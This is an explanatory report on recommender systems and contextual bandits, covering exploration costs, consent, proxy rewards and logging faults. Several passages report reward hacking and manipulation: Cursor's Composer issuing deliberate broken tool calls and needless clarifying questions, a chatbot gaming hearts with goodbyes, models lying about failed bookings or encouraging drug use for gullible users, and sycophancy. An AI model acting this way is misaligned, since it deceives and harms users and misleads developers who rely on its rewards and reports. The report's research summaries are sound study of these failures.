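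Su and colleagues at Google tried to measure the benefit of exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. An ordinary A/B test would miss much of this benefit, because if users in one half help the system discover a good video, users in the other half can see it too, and the comparison shows no difference. They therefore divided both the users and the videos. For example, 5% of users might explore 5% of the videos, while a comparison group has its own users and videos.

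In the exploring group, the system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had passed a set number of positive responses, it was no longer eligible for these slots and had to compete with the rest. Over three months, about 50% more videos in this group than in the comparison group went on to collect at least 10,000 further positive responses. The increase was similar at thresholds of one million and ten million, so the system was finding very popular videos as well as modestly popular ones.

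In a second experiment, Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger choice of videos by hiding a random part of the collection from some users for four weeks. The number of daily users who had a satisfying experience fell, and the gap widened over time. The measure of satisfaction came from a model that predicts survey answers. This experiment supports the argument only indirectly, because removing random videos differs from adding newly discovered ones.

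The third, more direct experiment added exploration to the system's ranking step, with more of it where the model was less certain, and compared the result with the normal system for six weeks. The number of satisfied daily users rose, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics. So exploration does not always leave users worse off overall, at least on a platform where people return often and there is far more new material to discover than in a shop with four offers.

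### Limits an operator can set

The simplest way to limit the loss is to explore less once the service has learned the basics. Microsoft suggested that some clients of Personalizer start at a 30% exploration rate and reduce it to 10%. In the shop example, that would cut the loss from 6,000 clicks per million visits to 2,000. Microsoft also warned that exploring less provides less information about changing trends. In Personalizer's apprentice mode, the service first learned to imitate the client's baseline policy, which avoided early experiments on users.

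Clients have less control over exploration in the newer version of Amazon Personalize's main recommendation method, because AWS manages it. AWS does label each exploratory item, so clients can still see which choices were exploratory.

Conservative bandits limit the total loss instead of the rate. Wu and colleagues introduce the idea with a fictional company that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. Their algorithm guarantees, with a probability that the operator chooses in advance, that:

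μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every t

Here μ(aₛ) is the expected reward of the action taken on visit s, μ₀ is the expected reward of the baseline action, and α is the largest fraction of the baseline's reward that the operator is willing to lose. The condition must hold for every t, which rules out a disastrous first week even if the service later recovers.

The algorithm keeps a running balance of expected clicks above the required minimum. Suppose the baseline offer gets clicks 5% of the time and α is 10%, so the service must average at least 4.5%. Each showing of the baseline adds 0.005 clicks to the balance. At first, a new offer might get no clicks, so the algorithm allows for a loss of 0.045 per trial and needs nine showings of the baseline to offset each one. Once it is almost certain from the data that the new offer gets more than 4.5%, further trials no longer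 reduce the balance.

Limiting the loss slows learning. The extra regret is roughly proportional to the number of options and to 1/α, so halving α, the permitted loss, roughly doubles it. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They tested the method only in simulations, with one baseline and four alternatives. With α at 10%, it eventually did nearly as well as an algorithm with no such limit.

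The guarantee protects the company's revenue better than it protects users, because it covers the running total. A service could give all its bad choices to one small group and still satisfy it. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to services that use context, but the limit still applies to the total. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which every choice must have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. This comes closer to protecting individuals, but the operator must know how well the baseline would do on each visit. Neither rule helps if the reward doesn't measure the harm, as would be the case with loans.

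A conservative bandit also relies on being able to return safely to the baseline. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that in full reinforcement learning, where actions affect later situations, an experiment can lead to a state from which even the baseline policy can't easily recover. For example, restoring the editors' ordering won't bring back a reader who has stopped visiting.

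To protect groups, an operator has to decide how to divide the losses from exploration between them. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, treat this as a bargaining problem. Suppose two groups of customers need the same information about a new offer. Learning separately, group A would lose 100 clicks and group B 60, but together they need to lose only 100. If exploring on group B loses even slightly fewer clicks, a system that minimises total regret will put the whole 100 on group B, which would have lost only 60 alone. In a standard solution from bargaining theory, the groups share the saving of 60 clicks equally, so group A loses 70 and group B loses 30. To apply such a rule, the service has to know who belongs to which group, and clients may have good reasons not to send it that information.

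Restricting the options a service can choose from seems to be the most useful limit for serious harms. A bandit can explore only the options on its list, so the client can remove anything that would be unacceptable for a person to receive at random. A lender could exclude loans that a visitor can't afford before the service makes its choice. Adobe's clients can also cap the number of times an offer appears, such as 100 showings in total or five per customer per week. A cap on total showings would stop an untested offer from reaching thousands of people before anyone had looked at the results. A code model has no finite list of options, so its operator has to rely on checks of what it writes.

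### Should users be told or asked?

Few people know when they are part of an online experiment. The best-known dispute is over a study published in 2014, in which Facebook changed the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread between them. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* cites the study as an example of research without informed consent. Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, note that companies' own A/B tests often receive even less ethical oversight than academic studies.

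The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has defended running some experiments without participants' consent. In a post for the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), she argues that it can be more ethical to test A against B than to impose A on everyone by intuition. Powerful people also take a risk with others when they impose an untested policy, but it doesn't look like an experiment. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to object to the test but not to the untested policy.

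Her argument is strongest when nobody knows which option is better, as when a bandit is first deployed and the alternative to exploring is a marketing team's guess. It is weaker later, when there is good evidence that an option is worse and the service still shows it to a fixed share of visitors. The operator then needs a different justification, such as a real chance that users' preferences have changed.

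Meyer and her colleagues later tested whether the illusion exists. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often approved of giving everyone A or giving everyone B, but disapproved of an experiment that compared them (summary quoted in Bownds, 2019, *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them*). Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes a scenario in which a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety rules. The director can print the rules on badges, put them on posters, or randomly assign patients to doctors with badges or doctors with posters and compare infection rates.

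Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer another explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that assigns people one or the other is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them object to experiments as such. The original studies asked each person about only one policy, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how people would have rated the policy they liked less. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiment was about as acceptable as that policy, with an average rating of 3.48 against 3.44. They argue that the other two scenarios, including the hospital one, had design flaws. Meyer's team objected to calling this reanalysis a correction, because it combined their data with new data.

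Later work has not settled the matter. Mazar and colleagues (2023) concluded that aversion to experiments does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that Mazar's direct replication did find the effect, and that the other six studies changed too many things at once to show why it disappeared in them. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, which concerns Norwegian government agencies, cites survey evidence that many people would rather give everyone the worse of two policies than assign the policies at random, a preference that dislike of the worse policy can't explain.

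For a personalisation service, Dietvorst and colleagues offer the more practical advice: leave out objectionable options. Instacart's price tests suggest that this is not always enough. Few shoppers would be shocked to find eggs at either $3.99 or $4.79, but many were angry that other people paid less for the same eggs at the same time, even though Instacart assigned the prices at random. Instacart defended the tests by distinguishing them from "surveillance pricing", which uses personal data to set prices, but ended them days later amid what Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* calls outrage.

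Secrecy was probably part of the problem. Straub and colleagues surveyed 499 American users of Facebook, X or Reddit about academic experiments on social media. In his later letter, Straub reports that nearly 40% valued transparency most, a larger share than chose any other factor, including the research's purpose and the experiment's effect. This is evidence that people want to be told about experiments, but not that they want to be asked each time. The survey also concerned researchers who send messages or deploy bots, so people may object less to a shop that reorders its offers.

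Asking users before every random choice would make most of these services unusable. A general notice with an opt-out is more realistic, though people who opt out would still benefit from what the system learns from others' visits, and the system would learn less about people like them. Services could also tell people afterwards. *Bartleby* (Zong and Matias, 2022) discusses how to design systems that give participants in online research a say, including through this kind of debriefing. A bandit that never stops has no natural moment for a debriefing, but a site could mark exploratory choices as they appear, using information that AWS's labels already provide.

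The case for asking users' consent before exploring is stronger when the stakes are higher. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* says that comparing health messages on social media usually carries minimal risk. For sensitive topics or potentially manipulative messages, it recommends a platform that the researchers control, where they can obtain consent or explain the experiment afterwards. A client that offers loans or medical advice could likewise explore only among users who have consented.

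## What happens when the reward differs from what users want?

A client usually can't measure what it cares about within minutes of a choice, so it rewards something it can measure, such as a click. Researchers call this stand-in a proxy. Microsoft warned Personalizer's clients that a service rewarded for clicks would seek them "at the expense of everything else", even if the content distracted users or did nothing for the business.

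Microsoft also warns about some rewards that sound more sensible. Suppose a video site rewards the proportion of each video that a viewer watches. Finishing a one-minute clip gives a reward of 1, while watching 20 minutes of a 30-minute documentary gives only 0.67, so the service will tend to favour short videos. Counting minutes instead would give the documentary 20 times the reward of the clip and favour long videos. If a site rewards shares on social media, the service may promote offensive or inflammatory posts, because people share them a lot. If the service can rearrange buttons to get more presses, some people will find the page harder to use because the buttons keep moving.

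Twitter's feed illustrates how far a proxy can be from what people say they want. Its ranking predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet, for example by replying or lingering on it. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the ten that the ranking put first, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

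The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings usually vary) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the ranked ones only slightly higher overall (by 0.06), and they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking, so the ranking would have counted as a success under a reward based on time.

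### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Cursor's model Composer had problems caused by smaller faults in how the training program turned users' responses into rewards. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

Composer works by calling tools, which are programs that read files or run commands. Sometimes it writes a call incorrectly and the tool can't run. At first, Cursor's training program discarded these examples, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward.

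Suppose Composer has a 20% chance of completing a hard task, and that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 earned by a broken call. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe these calls as deliberate, but training could produce them without any planning by the model. Each penalty for a failed attempt makes genuine attempts at similar tasks less likely and everything else, including a broken call, more likely. Cursor fixed the fault by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how Cursor noticed it.

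The second fault was harder to see. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, but a reply without an edit could not. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Cursor wants the model to ask when an instruction is ambiguous, so any one of these questions could have looked reasonable. However, the reward function never scored asking too many questions below making a risky edit. The share of replies with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't been monitoring it. Once the engineers saw the fall, they changed the reward function and the rate stabilised.

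Cursor's Tab model also earns a reward of 0 when it suggests nothing, and there the rule works as intended, because the programmer carries on typing. But a programmer who asks Composer for a change and gets an unnecessary question still doesn't have the change.

### Do live users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more faults to exploit, because any step between the user's response and the final reward may contain one. But they argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if the model doesn't help, so each attempted hack effectively alerts developers to a fault.

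In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview about a later version of the model, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then uses tricks that earn a better reward in the simulation. A model that trains on real work can't do this because there is no simulation to detect.

Composer's own record is less encouraging. Programmers who got a broken tool call were presumably annoyed, but the training program discarded their reactions along with the call. Cursor found the problem with the questions by watching a measure that was separate from the reward. Jackson and colleagues also say, correctly, that a higher reward means a better model by definition if the reward captures what users want, but reward hacking happens when it does not.

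The argument fails altogether when users like the behaviour. A mild example is Meta's chatbot, which learned partly from the hearts that people put on its replies. Han and colleagues found that people often used a heart to close a conversation, so past messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The word appeared in 0.72% of replies from the ordinary version, 2.0% from a version with a small weight on hearts and 2.8% from a version with a larger weight. In one conversation, the version with the larger weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions that gave weight to hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary one.

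In these live tests with users, the version that said goodbye most often also got the most hearts. The researchers noticed the problem by reading its replies. But goodbyes can't explain most of the 28% rise in hearts. Han and colleagues think the main cause was a more cheerful tone. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Flattery is a more serious problem because it can affect what people believe and do. Models that agree with users or praise them too readily are usually called sycophantic. In two experiments, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, even though sycophancy could worsen their judgement. A company that trained on these ratings would be training its model to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a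 ChatGPT update because it flattered users excessively.

Ratings of a deployed chatbot are consistent with this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to look for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The term covers conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. For example, some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the replies word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

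Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But when users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, the share was well below average. User ratings therefore seem able to catch harms that users notice before rating, but may reward harms they don't notice.

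The evidence is limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. A reward also doesn't have to follow raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Preference models predict what people will prefer and supply a reward for training. They gave Claude 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and looked at which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing answers by this score did not substantially change the proportion that were disempowering. That is better than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but the reward did not correct the problem.

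### Can a service learn to change its users?

A news service can get more clicks by learning what its readers like. It can also get more if its readers become easier to please, either because their interests change or because the less predictable readers leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls such changes auto-induced distributional shift, meaning changes in the data an algorithm receives that the algorithm itself has caused. These changes can be desirable, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the collision it predicted.

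Suppose 6% of readers click on a calm story and 5% click on an angry one, but the angry story raises the next day's click rate by two percentage points. A contextual bandit credits each choice only with its own reward, so it shows the calm story. A learner that plans ahead also counts the later clicks, so it shows the angry story, because 5 + 2 is more than 6. Changing readers' behaviour would increase total clicks in both cases, but the bandit can't respond to that incentive. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden.

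One experiment used a simple game to test whether learners would give up reward now for more later. One option earns 0.5 less now but 1 more in the next round. A learner that considers only the current reward should never choose this option, and ordinary one-step learners almost never did. Two changes to the learning method made learners more likely to choose it.

Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that selects among learners. In population-based training, several copies of a learner run side by side. At intervals, the program replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes the new copies' settings. Each copy still looks only one step ahead, but one that happens to invest in the future creates better conditions for itself, scores well and gets copied. They saw this investing behaviour more often with larger populations and more frequent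 selection.

A client could create a similar loop unintentionally. If it tries several learning settings for a month each and keeps the one that got the most clicks, it may select the setting that changed readers in ways that made them click more. The risk is presumably small with three or four settings, but it grows if the client or vendor automates the search.

The other change was to use Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each option, without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a one-step Q-learner chose the investing option 80–90% of the time. The learner mostly repeated its last choice, so when it invested, it had usually invested in the previous round too. It then attributed the reward from that earlier investment to its current choice. Similarly, a news service that shows a reader angry stories every day might attribute the reader's appetite for them to today's story,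 when last week's stories created it. Inverse propensity scoring should reduce this error.

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy, context swapping, which moves several learners between separate groups of users. A learner that works to change one group is then moved to another, so a different learner gets the benefit. Context swapping worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news service. In that simulation, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests more, and the audience often ended up being almost entirely one type of reader. The researchers had built these shifts into the simulation, so it shows that the choice of training method can speed them up, but not how fast they happen on real sites.

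A service can also change people without any incentive to do so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the recommender to show them. It compares a one-step recommender with one that plans ahead, and scores users' choices separately by their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

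| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the items users ended up choosing had no value when judged by their original tastes. The one-step recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, though less strongly. Ranking the two by engagement alone would have put the recommender that planned ahead first, which is the wrong order for anyone who minded the change in tastes.

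For the last row, Carroll and colleagues trained the planning recommender on all three scores at once, which penalised it for moving users too far. Engagement fell by 30%, to below the level of the one-step recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few businesses would agree. Engagement fell by only 14% when the recommender trained on a model of users learned from past data, which is all a real company would have.

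In the simulation, the planner could gain by changing users' tastes because users with certain tastes behaved more predictably and so were easier to engage. This may not be true of real users. It is also hard to say which changes in taste are bad. Someone who discovers jazz through a music service might be glad of the change, but a penalty for every departure from old tastes would discourage it too. A random feed is also only a rough guide to how tastes would have developed without the service.

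### Targeting the users who are easiest to manipulate

One-step learning offers no protection against manipulation that takes effect before the user gives feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this in conversations of only one or two turns. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which also predicted how the user would rate the conversation. Training then made highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely, and the next round used the updated model.

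| Conversation | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking a ticket when the booking system fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Conversations in which they went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
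| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters.

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about drug use wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% of users would reward harmful answers. These users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also do this when the profiles differed in some way other than gullibility.

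Such a small group can have this effect because the model can tell its members apart from other users. If the model had to give everyone the same answer, the ratings of the other 98% would outweigh the small group's. But a personalised system can earn a high reward from both groups by treating them differently, as a news service does when it shows football stories only to football fans.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing. They mixed ordinary safety training into every round, but the model still learned to manipulate people, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The safety training did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could give its developer false confidence. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the trained model scored about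 the same as the original.

Another remedy used a larger language model to check each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. This reduced the harm in some cases, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the therapy conversations, the filter removed the obvious cases, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to go to New York in bad weather. This manipulation would be harder for a filter to detect, and might also be harder for the user to notice.

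The study used simulated users, and the researchers decided in advance what those users would reward. They concede that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic. They reply that the result would hold if only a small minority of real users gave feedback of this kind, and the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied make that plausible. An experiment on real people in crisis would be hard to justify.

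How far the result applies to other services depends on what data the system has and what actions it can take. A shop's bandit that receives only the visitor's device type and chooses among four discounts has little scope for manipulation. A lender's bandit might receive data suggesting that a visitor is short of money, and its options might include an expensive loan that such visitors tend to accept. It could then learn to target them with that loan, even though it generates no text.

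### What happens to real users

The best recent evidence that a ranking system can change people comes from an experiment on X (formerly Twitter). In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched from it to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

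Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political views. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off. This probably explains the result, and may also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect. An operator that restores an earlier version of a system may therefore not undo the newer version's effects on users.

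The shift in opinions could be a side effect of promoting posts that people already tended to click on. The experiment does not show that X's system had learned to change opinions because doing so increased engagement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also does not show learned behaviour. It reports a set of experiments on how a flattering chatbot affects people's dealings with each other over time, but the researchers instructed the chatbot to flatter people, so it had not learned to do so from feedback. If the effect in the title holds in everyday use, it could increase the reward for a system that is rewarded whenever people come back.

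There is evidence from real users that people reward flattery and that a feed can change their opinions. But only simulations show a system learning to change people because doing so increases its reward, or learning to pick out the most vulnerable users.

### Better rewards and their costs

Microsoft advised clients to try different rewards on past data before using them, and to ask how somebody naive might misinterpret each one. This takes little effort and would probably have been enough to catch a preference for short videos. It is less useful for catching slow effects, because clients can learn from logs which items a new reward would favour, but not what readers would be like after six months of seeing them.

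Waiting longer before giving the reward brings it closer to what the client wants, but slows learning. For example, a shop could count a sale only if the customer keeps the goods for 30 days. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes this problem at Spotify, which wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. The service would learn very slowly about a new show if it waited two months for each reward, but the first few days of listening only imperfectly predict later listening.

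Spotify's solution was to predict the final reward and revise the prediction as more listening data arrived. If a listener returns to a show three times in the first week, the estimate rises immediately, and data from later weeks corrects it. In an A/B test on a system with hundreds of millions of users, this method did significantly better than using early signals alone or waiting for the full result. The method relies on early behaviour continuing to predict later behaviour. It would also work poorly for a news home page, where a policy goes stale within days.

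A long delay has another drawback, which follows from the work on changing users. A reward that covers two months of listening gives the service credit for anything that makes people listen more in that time, including a change in their tastes or habits. The client gets a better measure of lasting satisfaction but loses some of the protection that one-step learning gives against rewarding such changes.

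Another approach is to ask people what they want. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys that ask viewers whether a short video matches their interests. Few viewers answer, and those who do may differ from the rest, so Meta trained a model on the answers and uses its predictions to help rank videos for everybody. *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026) reports that 48.3% of the videos the older signals identified as interesting to users really were. The survey model raised this precision to 63.2%, so more than a third of its picks were still wrong.

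*Retentive Relevance* (2025) also trains a model on survey answers, to predict whether content will keep people coming back to a social media platform. In large A/B tests, the model increased engagement and retention and reduced exposure to low-quality content. Meta likewise reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. In these cases the company and its users both benefited, so the results do not show what a company would do if surveys showed that users preferred a feed they used less.

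Ranking by users' considered preferences can also have undesirable effects. Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets according to what each user said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it without adding tweets from the user's own side. But that choice reflects the researchers' view of what is good for society, which the users had not expressed. The study also had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a real platform might find more civil tweets from opponents that people would welcome.

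A model that predicts survey answers is still a proxy for what users want, and a service can exploit a proxy, as Meta's chatbot did with goodbyes. The company therefore has to keep surveying users to check whether the model's predictions still match their answers.

The last common remedy is to combine several rewards, so that a trick that raises one is likely to lower another. Meta did this with its chatbot. It needed a safety reward because people seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing was right, and the model that predicted hearts had learned the same bias. Han and colleagues limited the goodbyes mostly by keeping the weight on hearts small. They saw no repetitive goodbyes in the version with the smaller weight, though its use of "bye" still nearly tripled. Safety and helpfulness scores fell in both versions.

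Someone has to choose the weights, and a weighted sum always lets a gain in one score offset a loss in another. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and hearts a weight of 0.3, a reply that scores 0.1 lower for helpfulness still earns a higher total if it scores 0.3 higher for hearts, because it gains 0.09 and loses only 0.07. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, under which hearts would count only if the reply already scored well for helpfulness. More hearts could then never make up for an unhelpful reply. But the rule would still depend on how accurately the score measures helpfulness, and the company would have to decide how high that score must be.

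## What happens when the feedback data are wrong or falsified?

Even when the client has chosen a sensible reward, the record of what users did may be wrong. Software may lose clicks before they reach the service, or someone may send fake ones. The algorithm learns from these faulty records just as it does from accurate ones.

### Five faults, tested on MSN data

Agarwal and colleagues measured how far recording faults could mislead the Decision Service. They took one day of MSN data and randomly assigned 80% of the records to training and 20% to testing. They then put a fault into the training records and trained a policy on them. Using inverse propensity scoring, they estimated the policy's performance from the training records and again from the test records. With correct data, the two estimates always agreed to within 5%.

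| Fault | What the researchers changed | Gap between the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven reward delay | Moved the clicks on the two top articles ahead of the others | 1.3 times |
| Wrong probability | Overrode 10% of the service's choices | 3.0 times |
| Decision leaks in as a feature | Added a feature that marked the article the service had chosen | 8.7 times |
| Modified feature | Replaced the browsing history in 20% of records with a new reader's default values | 1.2 times |
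| Deleted feature | Removed readers' demographic details | 2.4 times |

The largest gap came from a feature that was 1 for the chosen article and 0 for every other. Programmers can add such a feature by accident, for example by storing the choice among the facts about the visit. A policy that learns to pick the article marked 1 will match the log on every visit. Suppose three articles would get clicks from 10%, 8% and 6% of readers. Inverse propensity scoring scales up each article's clicks to account for the visits when it wasn't shown, so this policy's estimated click rate is the sum of all three, 24%, although no real policy could get more than 10%. On the live page, the feature doesn't exist until the service has chosen an article, so the policy can't use it to choose.

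The wrong probabilities simulate a logging error that can occur when MSN's editors override the service, as they sometimes do, by locking a story at the top of the page. Logging systems often record the editors' story with the probability of the story the service chose. Suppose the service picks A with probability 0.8, and B and C with probability 0.1 each, but the editors lock B at the top for 1,000 visits and 80 readers click on it. The true click rate is 8%. The log gives B a probability of 0.8 on the 800 visits where the service picked A, and 0.1 on the other 200. The estimate divides clicks by the logged probability, so the 64 clicks in the first group count as 80 and the 16 in the second count as 160, giving a rate of 24%. The error grows with the number of options. On a page with 20 articles, the same mistake on only a tenth of visits would make B look 2.9 times as popular as it is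 (0.9 + 0.1 × 20).

Uneven delay distorts what the model learns by changing the order of the data. MSN held every record for ten minutes. Without that wait, clicks on some popular articles would reach the model first, and later records could outweigh what it had learned about those articles' importance. When the researchers used a constant learning rate, as Complex does, later records kept their full influence and the gap rose to 1.7 times.

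In the last two faults, the data about a reader differ between when the service makes a choice and when it learns from the result. A separate program may update the reader's browsing history in between, or a database failure may make the reader's age unavailable to a model that has learned to depend on it.

These ratios measure how badly an operator would misjudge a policy, not how many clicks the site would lose. The researchers also chose the size of each fault, so wrong probabilities might look less serious if editors overrode 1% of choices instead of 10%. But the faults are realistic, since the team had seen at least four of the five in practice.

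### Why nothing looks broken

Any of these faults can occur without producing an error message, because each record still contains a context, an action, a probability and a permissible reward, and the service still answers every request.

Personalizer replaced a missing reward with a default score, usually 0, which made the gap particularly easy to overlook. According to Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop*, the service logged late rewards but did not learn from them. A purchase that the shop's site failed to report therefore looked the same as a visit without a purchase. If the free-shipping offer led to a new checkout page, and a programmer forgot to make that page report purchases, the offer would earn 0 however many people bought, and the service would soon show it only in its random picks.

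Duplicate reports can make an option look better than it is. If a page reported every purchase twice and the client had set Personalizer to add rewards together, the offer would get double credit. Clients could prevent this by choosing the setting that kept only the earliest reward.

The client might mistake double reporting for success, because Microsoft measured Personalizer's performance as the sum of the rewards the client sent. To find the fault, the client would have to compare that total with an independent record, such as its sales accounts.

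Microsoft's *Personalizer frequently asked questions* advised clients whose results had deteriorated to check that all their rewards had arrived. Clients could also look up when the model had last changed, and an old date suggested that they were sending no data. A recent date was less informative, because the service could presumably keep training on default scores if the site requested choices but did not report rewards.

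Microsoft's *Where and how to use Personalizer* recommended that clients avoid recording the wrong probability by removing unsuitable options before asking for a choice. A client that had to reject a choice afterwards was supposed to leave learning off for that visit, even if it showed the service's second choice instead.

The cause of a fault can be hard to find even after someone notices the symptoms. The Decision Service stored enough information to replay a live run exactly, including its random choices. Agarwal and colleagues diagnosed several failures by finding where the replay departed from the original, which in some cases revealed that the system had dropped data. Replays also helped them trace a poor MSN model to a bug in the learning software. The model had started from an older one whose training data covered too narrow a range, which caused the software to reset the limits on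 its predictions to values that did not fit the real rewards.

Other faults come from poor communication between companies. The team needed several weeks to reproduce TrackRevenue's click statistics consistently, partly because TrackRevenue changed how it collected them and the team learned the details piecemeal.

### Resets and slow starts

A client could also damage its own model by changing a setting. When a client changed the exploration rate or the way Personalizer handled rewards, the service reset the model and retrained it on at most the last two days of data. One client, who wanted to extend the waiting time for rewards to 24 hours, asked in *Best practice when dealing with model reset* (Perry, 2022) whether the model would lose months of training. A Microsoft employee confirmed that a reset erased all the trained weights and policies, but said the client could export the policy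 first and import it afterwards.

Microsoft's advice to reduce exploration over time could lead clients into this problem, because the reduction triggered a reset. A shop with a stable catalogue could lose a lot, while a news site would lose little because most of what it learned last week is out of date.

Resets were worst for small clients. Microsoft said that the service needed a few thousand rewards before it ranked options well, and recommended it for decisions made at least 500 times a day. A client at that minimum would take six days to collect 3,000 rewards. Two days of data would give it only 1,000, so after a reset it would again have too few to rank options well. It would need 200 days to collect the 100,000 interactions that Microsoft recommended for evaluating and improving policies offline.

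While the model was empty, Personalizer gave every option the same probability, so users got random choices unless the client had started in apprentice mode. Microsoft kept each client's data separate, so a small shop couldn't speed up learning by using data from larger ones. Adobe warns that the recommendation system in Adobe Commerce, its software for online shops, may never finish learning if most products get too little traffic, and that its progress indicator can seem stuck.

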